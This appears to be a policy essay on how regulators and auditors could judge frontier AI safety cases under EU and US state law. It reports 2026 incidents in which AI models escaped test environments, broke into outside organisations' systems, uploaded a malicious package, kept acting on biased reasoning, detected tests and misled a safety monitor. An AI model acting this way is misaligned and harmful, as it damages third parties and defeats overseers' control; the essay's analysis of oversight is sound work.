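The hardest case so far concerns models that escaped during testing. In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent broke out of its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating both companies. Relying on that report, Constantin (2026) writes in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that the companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests for more information. Those requests don't mean that the Commission had found either company's risk assessment inadequate.

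Some lawyers argue that the AI Act doesn't cover these incidents, because it exempts research and testing. If they are right, the Commission can ask how a company assesses the models it sells in Europe but not how it contained an unreleased one. An assessment could then satisfy the law while leaving out the stage when the model did the damage.

The Commission may also have too few staff. Forty of the AI Office's 140 staff members work on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández (*40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). The office can appoint outside experts, and the Code relies partly on external evaluators, but the Commission has had to ask specialists what qualifications and independence those evaluators should have.

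### Three American state laws

The three state laws share most of their wording. They define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out cyberattacks or certain crimes without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. The main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These duties don't cover models trained with less computing power, even if they are highly capable and dangerous.

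California's law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), requires such a developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. The framework must cover ten subjects, including the thresholds at which a model could become catastrophic, the safeguards, and the use of outside evaluators. When the developer releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results. It may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but must describe the redactions as far as it safely can.

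These laws also require frameworks to address risks from a company's internal use of its models, which the AI Act may not cover. But they would not necessarily require a company to report an escape like those of summer 2026. If a model breaks into another firm's computers and injures nobody, the company must report it only in limited circumstances, such as when the model deceived its developer to get around the controls in a way that showed a materially greater catastrophic risk.

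The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* bars large developers from operating without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement covers owners, addresses and contacts, not safety. The new office may later require companies to send it their frameworks, but the Act gives it no express power to reject them.

The bill New York's legislature passed in June 2025 went further. It prohibited companies from deploying models that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025). A judge could have used those words to decide whether a release was too dangerous. In March 2026 the governor signed an amendment that replaced the earlier law and left out the prohibition. Companies no longer had to guess what risk a court would call unreasonable, but that difficulty was not unique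 to AI, since courts already apply similarly broad tests to workplaces.

California also dropped a requirement for independent audits, which were due to start in 2030. A California State Assembly committee analysis lists it among the provisions that legislators removed in response to opposition.

Illinois requires audits, and California and New York have no equivalent duty, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the company must show the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published. The company may make the auditor read them on its premises and restrict note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

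The auditor assesses the company's internal controls and whether the company has followed the law, which requires it to follow its own framework. In the earlier example, the auditor could report that the filters missed their 99% target. The law does not require the auditor to decide whether 99% was a sensible target.

### What a court could make of the wording

The state laws do use the word "adequacy". A framework must describe how the company approaches, or in New York "handles", "reviewing assessments and adequacy of mitigations" before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company. A court could penalise a company whose framework omitted this description. A ruling that the safeguards themselves were inadequate would be hard to justify on those words alone, because they require the company to describe its review.

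The duty to "comply with" the framework is easier to enforce, but it gives developers a reason to make vague promises. A violation is much harder to show when a developer has promised "appropriate safeguards" than when it has promised to block 99% of dangerous requests and blocks only 97%. A developer can also lower its target. It must publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days of a material change, but the three laws don't require the justification to be good.

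New York's requirement to describe these matters "in detail" could limit how vague companies can be. In *Seven County*, the US Supreme Court largely let a federal agency decide how much detail its environmental study needed. A New York judge has less reason to defer to a private company writing about its own product. If the company wrote only "appropriate safeguards" on the subject, the judge could reasonably find that its framework wasn't detailed.

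The rule against false statements comes closest to a test of the assessment itself. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, as published by Public.Law, forbids a "materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" unless the developer made it "in good faith" and it "was reasonable under the circumstances". New York and Illinois have the same rule.

Suppose a developer tests its new model only on school chemistry questions, then announces that the model poses very little biological risk. The Attorney General could argue that the announcement is misleading because readers would assume the company had run relevant tests. Even if the developer sincerely believed its claim, the exception also requires the claim to be reasonable. The court would then have to look at the evidence behind the claim, much as English judges in *Bridges* looked at what the police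 had done to find out whether their software was biased.

That route has limits because a forecast of low risk is hard to prove false before a disaster, and the Attorney General may not know what tests the company skipped. California and Illinois protect safety staff who report violations, which should help bring skipped tests to light. Only the Attorney General can seek the civil penalties, whereas environmental groups bring many of the cases that challenge a federal agency's impact statement.

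An Illinois auditor has to report whether the company "substantially complied". The auditor can overlook a report published a day late but must explain any material deviation, which ought to include skipping the only test for biological risk before a major release.

Penalties are small in all three states. A first violation costs at most $1 million, which is 0.01% of revenue for a company earning $10 billion a year, and later ones cost up to $3 million each in New York and Illinois. The EU's limit of 3% of revenue would allow a $300 million fine against the same company. A state lawsuit might still do more harm than the fine alone, since it could make internal test results public.

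### Promises to the White House and to the public

On 29 September 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports the accord's first firm deadlines. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

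Under that schedule, the companies are due to choose their auditors before anyone has settled the standards. An auditor could begin by checking whether a company follows its own rules, but would have no common minimum for judging those rules. The accord also lacks the legal penalties that back the Illinois audit, though it could still become relevant in Illinois. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that the state can accept compliance with federal rules or guidance if these are at least substantially equivalent, including on audits.

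OpenAI has made a more specific promise. In September 2026 it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access. When it described its new rules in November, it introduced safety cases and said a central system could stop a training job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. An outside reviewer could test that claim by issuing unannounced halt orders and timing the response. It is much harder to test whether a model is safe enough to train further, and the response time would be only one piece of evidence.

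A voluntary promise can become enforceable if the company puts it in a framework that the law requires it to follow. If OpenAI wrote its safety-case requirement into the framework it publishes under California law, skipping a safety case would violate its duty to comply with that framework. The company would therefore have a reason to word the requirement loosely or leave it in a separate document.

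### Amodei's proposal

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that Congress require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators working inside the companies. He opposes a general pause, but under his proposal the government could block risky training, and a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

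California's Attorney General can penalise a company after it breaks its framework, but an official with the power Amodei describes could block training before it starts. The assessment would then be used to decide whether training may go ahead, and the official would need a test for which risks are too high. None of the three state laws provides one.

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that end up serving the companies they are meant to control, as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). The charge has some basis, because a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars can pay for evaluators more easily than a new rival can, and Anthropic already has experience working with them. The leaders of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had backed Amodei's call for a slowdown in September, but they also run large companies.

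The best reply is that the plan would burden the frontier developers it targets. A compulsory wait hurts the company with the strongest model most, because it delays the use of that model while competitors catch up. Lawmakers could also exempt small companies, as the states did with their $500 million threshold. But a small company that grew quickly would still face the full burden just as it became a serious competitor. Congress could reduce that problem by paying for the testing.

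### How much an outside reviewer can see

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show that what a reviewer can check depends on access. When METR had only the misalignment report to read, it could criticise an argument but couldn't check whether Anthropic had described its tests correctly. Deeper access later let it dispute whether models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. But Anthropic redacted much of the key evidence from that later work, so readers had to trust METR. That is better than relying only on Anthropic if METR is independent and competent.

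Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose a scale for telling readers how much to trust such work. It has four AI Assurance Levels:

- At level 1, the best practice when they wrote, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can speak mainly about a particular system.
- At level 2, they see more private information, rely less on the company's statements and examine the company as a whole.
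- Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. At level 4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company.

The proposal recommends level 1 for frontier AI generally and level 2 soon for the leading companies. To reach the higher levels, auditors might need access to a model's internal workings, records of how the company used its computers, and interviews with staff. If a company said it had never trained a model beyond a certain size, for example, an auditor could check the computing records for an undisclosed training run, which the published report would not reveal.

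On this scale, METR's review of the misalignment section offers limited assurance, even if its reasoning is good. METR's later work looks closer to level 2 because of the access METR had, but it covered one kind of risk and wasn't an audit of the whole company.

An auditor with access still has a conflict of interest if the company it audits picks and pays it. Illinois bars the auditor and the company from holding a financial interest in each other, and bars payment that depends on the result. But a company that dislikes a critical report can hire a different auditor the following year, just as a maker of breast implants could change certifiers. Brundage and colleagues propose discouraging this with standard contract terms, waiting periods before people move between auditors and developers, and a body that can revoke an auditor's accreditation. Several co-authors work for organisations, including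 METR, that could win auditing contracts. That gives them an interest in more audits, although a body that could revoke accreditation would also constrain their employers.

Brundage and colleagues also want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse when those conditions change. If an Illinois auditor approved a company's procedures in January and the company released a much stronger model in March, the release would trigger a new review under the proposal, but the next audit under Illinois law might be ten months away.

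## Which standards of adequacy could be applied to frontier AI safety cases?

Reviewers could apply six standards from environmental, data protection and safety law to frontier AI safety cases. The two most helpful now would require a safety case to contain no false or untested premise and to reasonably explain why its evidence supports its conclusion. Rules about timing and coverage are easy to check, but a weak argument can satisfy them. The ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") standard is good for finding precautions a developer neglected, but its calculations require probabilities that nobody has. A standard that allows no reasonable scientific doubt would stop almost every release.

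| Standard | What the developer would have to do | What the reviewer would need to see |
|---|---|---|
| Completed before the decision | Finish the safety case before a set point, such as first staff use or public release | Dated drafts, and records of when people began using the model |
| Required topics covered, with reasons | Address each listed risk and justify each rating | The safety case, and a record of who can use the model and with what safeguards |
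| No false or untested premise | Identify what the argument depends on, and check it | Full test transcripts and settings, and access to the test systems |
| Reasonable and reasonably explained | Show how the evidence leads to the conclusion | All the results, including unfavourable ones |
| Risk as low as reasonably practicable | Adopt each further precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate | The precautions the developer rejected, with their costs and expected benefits |
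| No reasonable scientific doubt | Remove every reasonable doubt that the model is safe | The relevant research, and the views of experts who disagree with the developer |

### 300 tests without a failure

A developer might claim that its new chatbot will not give dangerous help to anyone trying to make a biological weapon. Its evidence might be that the chatbot refused all 300 dangerous requests the developer tested it with.

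A model that failed 1% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of passing all 300 tests (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049), and a worse model would have a smaller chance. If the model passes them all, the developer can therefore say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is no higher than about 1%. The true rate may be zero, but the results are also consistent with up to 10,000 failures in a million similar requests. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take about three million tests without a failure. At a 1% failure rate, a user who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of getting dangerous help at least once.

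Even the 1% limit holds only if the tests are independent and representative. If the developer wrote 30 requests and reworded each ten times, and the model treats all ten versions alike, there are effectively 30 tests and the limit is nearly 10%. If every test was in English, but 5% of real dangerous requests are in other languages and the model fails 40% of those, the overall failure rate is at least 2%, and more tests in English would not reveal it.

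### Before which decision?

One standard could require the developer to finish its safety case before a particular decision, such as the decision to release the model. A reviewer can check this quickly, but has to know which decision sets the deadline. If the deadline were release, a developer would meet it by finishing the safety case the day before, however weak the argument was.

Frontier models can do harm before release. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems. All four happened during tests that the company regularly runs before release, so a safety case due at release would have come too late.

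A deadline set at release would never arrive for a model that a company only uses internally. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported in August on an internal model that Anthropic had no plans to release. The model was somewhat more capable than Claude Mythos 5 and had not been through Anthropic's full set of pre-deployment tests, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

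It would be better to require a first safety case before a developer's staff start using a model, and an updated one before release. But the earlier the deadline, the less evidence the developer has. Before training, it has no model to test and can only explain choices such as what it will leave out of the training data.

### What the list of topics leaves out

If the law only requires a developer to assess the risk that its model could help with biological weapons and to give reasons for its rating, the 300 tests probably satisfy it. A more useful list of requirements would also include saying who can use the model and which safeguards apply to those users.

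Anthropic missed a group of this kind. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters meant to stop its models from helping with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where outside contractors gave feedback on the models. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. The setting that switched off the filters also switched off the logging, so finding flagged exchanges later would have required going back to the raw transcripts.

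Anthropic's February 2026 risk report did not cover these platforms. The company reviewed the exchanges and found no clearly concerning misuse, but The Next Web reports that Anthropic raised its rating of the risk in February from "very low" to "low". Anthropic also wrote that the discovery made other, similar problems more likely. If the developer with the 300 tests had run them with its filters on, the tests would not have covered contractors who used the model with the filters off.

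A required list of risks helps only with those its drafters thought of, and they have to decide where a risk begins. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) ask, for example, whether a model's pursuit of the wrong goal becomes a hazard only once it could cause billions of dollars of damage, and who decides.

### A test that was supposed to be offline

The claim about the chatbot depends on premises that the developer may never have written down. For example, real requests have to resemble the tests, and the filters have to work the same way in the product as they did in testing. If a premise is false or nobody has checked it, the developer has not established its claim, even if the claim is true.

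Even a simple premise can go unchecked, as it did in the four incidents. An outside partner built exercises that required Claude to find hidden text on a target computer. The instructions said that Claude had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In seven runs, each lasting roughly 10 to 34 hours, four models went beyond the exercise. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 systems installed it. Because these were tests of hacking ability, the models ran without the safeguards Anthropic puts on its released products. An engineer could have checked the connection in minutes by trying to open a website from the test machine.

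Anthropic's first explanation had a similar weakness. On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three of the incidents as closer to operational failures than to misbehaviour, because Claude kept writing that the internet it had reached was a simulation. Researchers later reran Mythos 5 from points in the transcript, with clearer signs that its surroundings were real. The model mostly carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In September Anthropic concluded that Claude's reasoning had been biased towards continuing, and that the company should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude had written.

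Reviewers can check only the premises they notice, using the records they can search. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and missed a set of transcripts that contained the fourth incident, from January. It then searched about 481 million, which few outside reviewers could do, and found no other incidents as serious.

Some false premises don't affect the conclusion. Anthropic miscounted an answer in its staff survey, for example, but this did not change METR's view of the conclusion. A reviewer should therefore ask whether the conclusion would still hold after the premise is corrected. The case for running the offline tests without safeguards would not, because it depended on isolation.

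### What 16 employees can show

The developer's 300 tests cannot reasonably support the claim that the model "will not" give dangerous help. They could support the claim that the model fails on fewer than one in 100 requests like those in the tests, if the developer also shows that the tests were independent and typical. The developer would then have to explain why a failure rate of up to 1% is acceptable.

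METR applied much the same standard to that staff survey. According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic asked 16 employees whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. An employee who chose it might have thought the chance was 1% or 49%, so even 16 answers of "Unlikely" could not show that the risk was very low.

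Five employees first gave higher answers. Anthropic followed up with those five and said they had been thinking of a different threshold or had changed their minds. METR saw no sign of strong pressure, but pointed out that following up only on the worrying answers could bias the result. A reviewer who saw only the final count would not have known about the original answers or the follow-up.

This standard is weaker for judging how safe is safe enough, since an argument can be reasonable by the developer's own threshold. Anthropic's trigger for its strictest concern about novel weapons used to be a model that could "significantly help" dangerous people. According to The Next Web, the company changed it to a model that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise, and said that its models might meet the old description but not the new one. There may be good reasons for the change,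 but Buhl and colleagues argued in 2024 that a safety case has to give such reasons.

Anthropic has said that it is difficult to set a precise or quantitative target for the safeguards meant to keep its models from helping with weapons. That fairly describes the science, but without a target a reviewer can't judge whether a result such as 1% is adequate.

### Precautions the developer left out

ALARP would require the developer to look beyond the 300 tests and consider what else it could do to reduce the risk. Suppose people make 1,000 dangerous requests a year, so a 1% failure rate means ten failures, and a second filter would stop half of them for £5 million a year. If one failure in 10,000 led to an attack that killed 1,000 people, and each death prevented is worth £2 million, preventing a failure would be worth £200,000 on average, and preventing five would be worth £1 million. British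 inspectors once suggested that, for high risks to the public, a safety measure should be required unless it costs more than about ten times its benefit. The filter would cost five times its benefit, so the developer would have to install it. If only one failure in a million led to such an attack, the filter would cost 500 times its benefit and the developer could refuse it, but nobody has the data to choose between those two rates.

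Adding a second filter might also help less than it appears to. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) suggests assessing AI safeguards for what engineers call common mode failure, in which several protections fail in the same way at the same time. If two filters both miss requests written in code, the second adds little protection against people who use code.

Weighing the cost of precautions against the harm they might prevent does not work for the worst risks. Feakins and colleagues note that if a model had even a negligible chance of causing human extinction, the severity would appear to be infinite. They think ALARP eases the problem, because a developer may stop once further precautions would be grossly disproportionate. But no finite cost is disproportionate to an infinite harm, so a reviewer who took the infinite severity literally would have to demand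 every precaution, including not building the model.

ALARP is more useful for finding neglected precautions. Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 with exercises meant to teach it to respect boundaries, such as impossible tasks that rewarded it for giving up. Staff found a version trained without the exercises much more usable, and Anthropic released that one. Anthropic now says that removing the exercises was a mistake and probably made Mythos 5 more misaligned.

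Anthropic's decision to drop the exercises was easier to defend at the time, because its tests showed only a small difference, within the normal variation between training runs, and it had weak evidence that the exercises made the model lazy. A reviewer applying the ALARP standard, which requires risk to be "as low as reasonably practicable", would have asked for better evidence before letting the company drop a precaution it had already built. British nuclear inspectors can first compare a plant with established codes and good practice, but Feakins and colleagues point out that frontier AI has no comparable standards yet.

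### Doubts that nobody can remove

The 300 tests do not meet a standard of no reasonable scientific doubt, because they are consistent with a 1% failure rate. Three million tests would not meet it either if experts could reasonably doubt that they were representative. Anthropic calls building tests that give a representative picture of how a model behaves in use "an open research problem", and a developer that honestly says this has admitted a reasonable doubt about whether its tests are representative.

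Applying the standard to a whole model would therefore amount to a ban, which some people would welcome for a technology that might cause a catastrophe. Even the EU's habitat rule has an exception for overriding public interests, and an AI version would need a similar one. An official would then have to decide when a medical breakthrough, for instance, justified an unresolved risk of catastrophe.

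Proof beyond reasonable doubt could work as a standard for narrow claims. For example, a developer can prove to that standard that a test computer is offline by unplugging the network cable and using a machine with no wireless hardware. It would make sense to require that level of certainty before testing a model's hacking ability with its safeguards off.

### Few statistics and models that notice tests

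Engineers who assess a chemical plant can count how often valves of the same type have stuck. AI developers have no such record for how often a model's advice leads to a weapon, and each new model may behave differently from the last. Their tests also can't show which model is more dangerous once every strong model gets full marks. Axios reported that Anthropic, in its August risk report, said it was less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in earlier ones because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in capability.

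Safety engineers usually judge a product in the setting where people will use it. McDermid and colleagues give the example of a humanoid robot. In a care home it has to be gentle with frail residents, while in a factory it may mainly need a way to switch off its autonomy during maintenance. A general-purpose model may work in both places and in thousands of others. One of the researchers had advised on an electric motor that carmakers could fit in several positions, and analysing all its possible uses proved harder than analysing one actual design.

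A model, unlike a valve, might also behave differently because someone is inspecting it. In March 2026, METR thought that Anthropic's alignment tests of Opus 4.6 might be weaker than they looked because the model could detect that it was being tested. METR also noted some minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed.

Tests can understate or overstate the risk. A model that suspects it is being tested may behave well because it thinks someone is watching, or badly because it thinks nothing is real. When Anthropic recreated part of the Mythos 5 incident, the model took a severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for the newer Claude Opus 5. But in every harmful run, the model had correctly concluded that some part of the situation was fake. These figures show that Mythos 5 was more reckless in the simulation, but not how often either model would do the same to a real company.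 The developer with 300 tests can't solve the same problem by adding a safety margin, because it doesn't know whether its tests understate or overstate the risk.

### Reviews that arrive after the release

METR began its official review of Anthropic's February report on 6 March and published it on 8 May. By then Anthropic had a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, which the review did not cover. Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to a model, its software or its users can make an audit's conclusions misleading within days or weeks.

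The delay also gave METR evidence that no reviewer could have had before release, including months of public use without credible reports of Opus 4.6 automating dangerous research. Several weeks of public use had likewise made METR more confident in its March review. A reviewer deciding on release day would have had only Anthropic's own evidence.

One remedy is to release a model to a small group first and review what happens, which would reveal common failures but not rare disasters. Buhl and colleagues sketched another, in which the safety case allows in advance for a year of improvements in how people prompt the model and build software around it. The developer must write a new case once the improvements exceed that allowance. This would save reviewers from starting again after every minor update, as long as someone measures the improvements.

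### How well can experts judge?

Few reviewers can assess these arguments, and the best evidence suggests that they often disagree. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), experienced AI safety researchers scored research proposals written by a model. Before discussing the proposals, they preferred the same one only 53% of the time, when chance alone would give 50%. Agreement rose to 68% when they had discussed their scores in pairs and felt strongly about their answers. Some disagreements were about whether a technique would work, and others arose because someone had misread the proposal.

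The final benchmark kept only pairs in which one proposal had scored at least two points higher out of five. Even on these 92 fairly clear cases, experts agreed only an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the labels 60% of the time. Almost all the models' scores were close enough to 50% that chance could explain them.

The results on research proposals suggest that one expert's verdict on a close case depends heavily on which expert a regulator hires. They also support having reviewers discuss a case in pairs before they decide. The results may apply less to safety cases, because spotting a gap in an argument may be easier than predicting which project will succeed. For example, anyone who knows some statistics can find the gap in the 300-test claim.

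Models can help reviewers in narrower ways. Anthropic let an instance of Mythos 5 read the company's internal messages, documents and code, and asked whether the August risk report was faithful to them. The review took 24 minutes, far less than a human with the same access would have needed. The Next Web reports that the review described one section as "more reassuring than the full record supports". Anthropic published the criticism and called it fair.

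An AI reviewer can also accept an explanation too readily. When Anthropic ran one of its monitoring systems on the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. With that reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about 50%. A regulator that used a model to review safety cases should therefore show it the raw evidence separately from the developer's explanation.

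### The argument over AI safety cases

In 2024, Buhl and colleagues argued for AI safety cases on two grounds. Writing out the whole argument exposes gaps, and developers can choose methods that suit a new system, so the approach won't go out of date as quickly as fixed rules. Their sample argument was that a model was not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They acknowledged that more dangerous models would need other arguments, and that nobody yet knew how to assure the safety of such models reliably.

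The strongest recent criticism comes from Feakins and colleagues, who support safety cases in other industries but argue that AI researchers have borrowed the name without much of the method. Their main complaint is that AI safety cases mostly argue that a finished model is safe because its developer tested it and found nothing wrong. An aircraft is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, not because it didn't crash in tests. They want AI safety cases to begin with development and continue until the developer retires the model, and they warn that the current approach risks "paper safety", in which the document merely confirms a decision.

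They also object to placing evidence directly under a claim without an argument between them, as one published template for cyberattack risks does. The 300-test claim has the same fault, because the developer goes straight from "no failures" to "will not help".

The criticism of relying on tests is persuasive, and the Mythos 5 exercises support it, since the important decision came during training. But the proposed alternative may not settle the hardest questions. Unlike aircraft engineers, who know why a stronger wing is safer, AI developers often don't know why a training method works. Anthropic could not find a single cause of Mythos 5's biased reasoning even with full access to its training records. A complete history of training decisions would help a reviewer find neglected precautions, but it might not show that the model is safe.

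Other critics expect safety cases to do harm. AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thinks that writing them would have bad effects on how researchers think, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way to collect evidence about risk throughout development. This answers the objection only if developers use safety cases that way. A company months from a planned release has a strong incentive to look for arguments in favour of releasing, which is the confirmation bias that Nancy Leveson described in other industries.

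One possible remedy, suggested in an influential early paper on AI safety cases, is to review each safety case alongside a "risk case", in which a second team argues that the model is dangerous. Feakins and colleagues dismiss the idea because Britain's Ministry of Defence, among others, considered risk cases and rejected them. But a risk case would cost little compared with training the model, and the second team might well have asked whether the 300 tests included other languages.

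Legal scholars have had a similar debate about impact assessments for algorithms. *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2021), by the American law professor Andrew Selbst, argues that these assessments depend on knowledge only the developer has, which gives the developer considerable discretion even under a law that looks strict. Its commercial incentives shape how it uses that discretion, so Selbst concluded that lawmakers should design assessments with those incentives in mind. For safety cases, this is a reason to specify the raw evidence a developer must hand over as well as the headings its document must have.

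### Should a company get deference?

American judges defer to federal agencies partly because of the agencies' expertise. A frontier developer knows more about its model than any judge or regulator, so if expertise were the only reason for deference, the developer would deserve at least as much deference as an agency.

But an agency is supposed to act for the public, and it answers to elected officials. A company profits from the release, and much of its evidence is secret. Brundage and colleagues write that outsiders are right to be sceptical of companies "checking their own homework", given how that has gone in other industries. Agencies can also become attached to their projects, as the US Forest Service's losses in court suggest. Still, when Australian judges reviewed Santos's drilling plan, any deference was due to the regulator that had accepted it, not to Santos. Under the American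 state AI laws, no regulator accepts a company's assessment before a court reviews it.

The incidents of 2026 strengthen the case against simply trusting the developer. According to a follow-up letter published by the office of US Rep. Casar, nothing in Anthropic's response suggested that its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. Anthropic began reviewing its transcripts two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure.

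In its defense, Anthropic published the incidents, corrected its February rating and gave METR wide access to investigate. These actions are evidence of honesty, and a developer that hides its mistakes deserves less trust. But an honest company can still be wrong, as Anthropic was about its contractors' filters and about what Mythos 5 believed.

The best argument for some deference to developers is that reviewers may be no better at judging risk. If experts often disagree about the same proposal, a reviewer who overrules a developer on a close technical judgement may just be replacing one guess with another. A sensible compromise would let the developer choose its methods within a reasonable range, but not defer to it on whether its premises are true. A regulator or legislature should decide how much risk is acceptable, because other people bear that risk and expertise in machine learning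 doesn't settle how much is acceptable.

The chatbot's developer could then choose between 300 typed requests and 100 long conversations. It would have to let the reviewer see every transcript and add requests, for example in other languages. If the legal limit were one failure in 10,000 requests, the developer would need about 30,000 representative tests without a failure, or other equally strong evidence, even if it believed a 1% failure rate was good enough.
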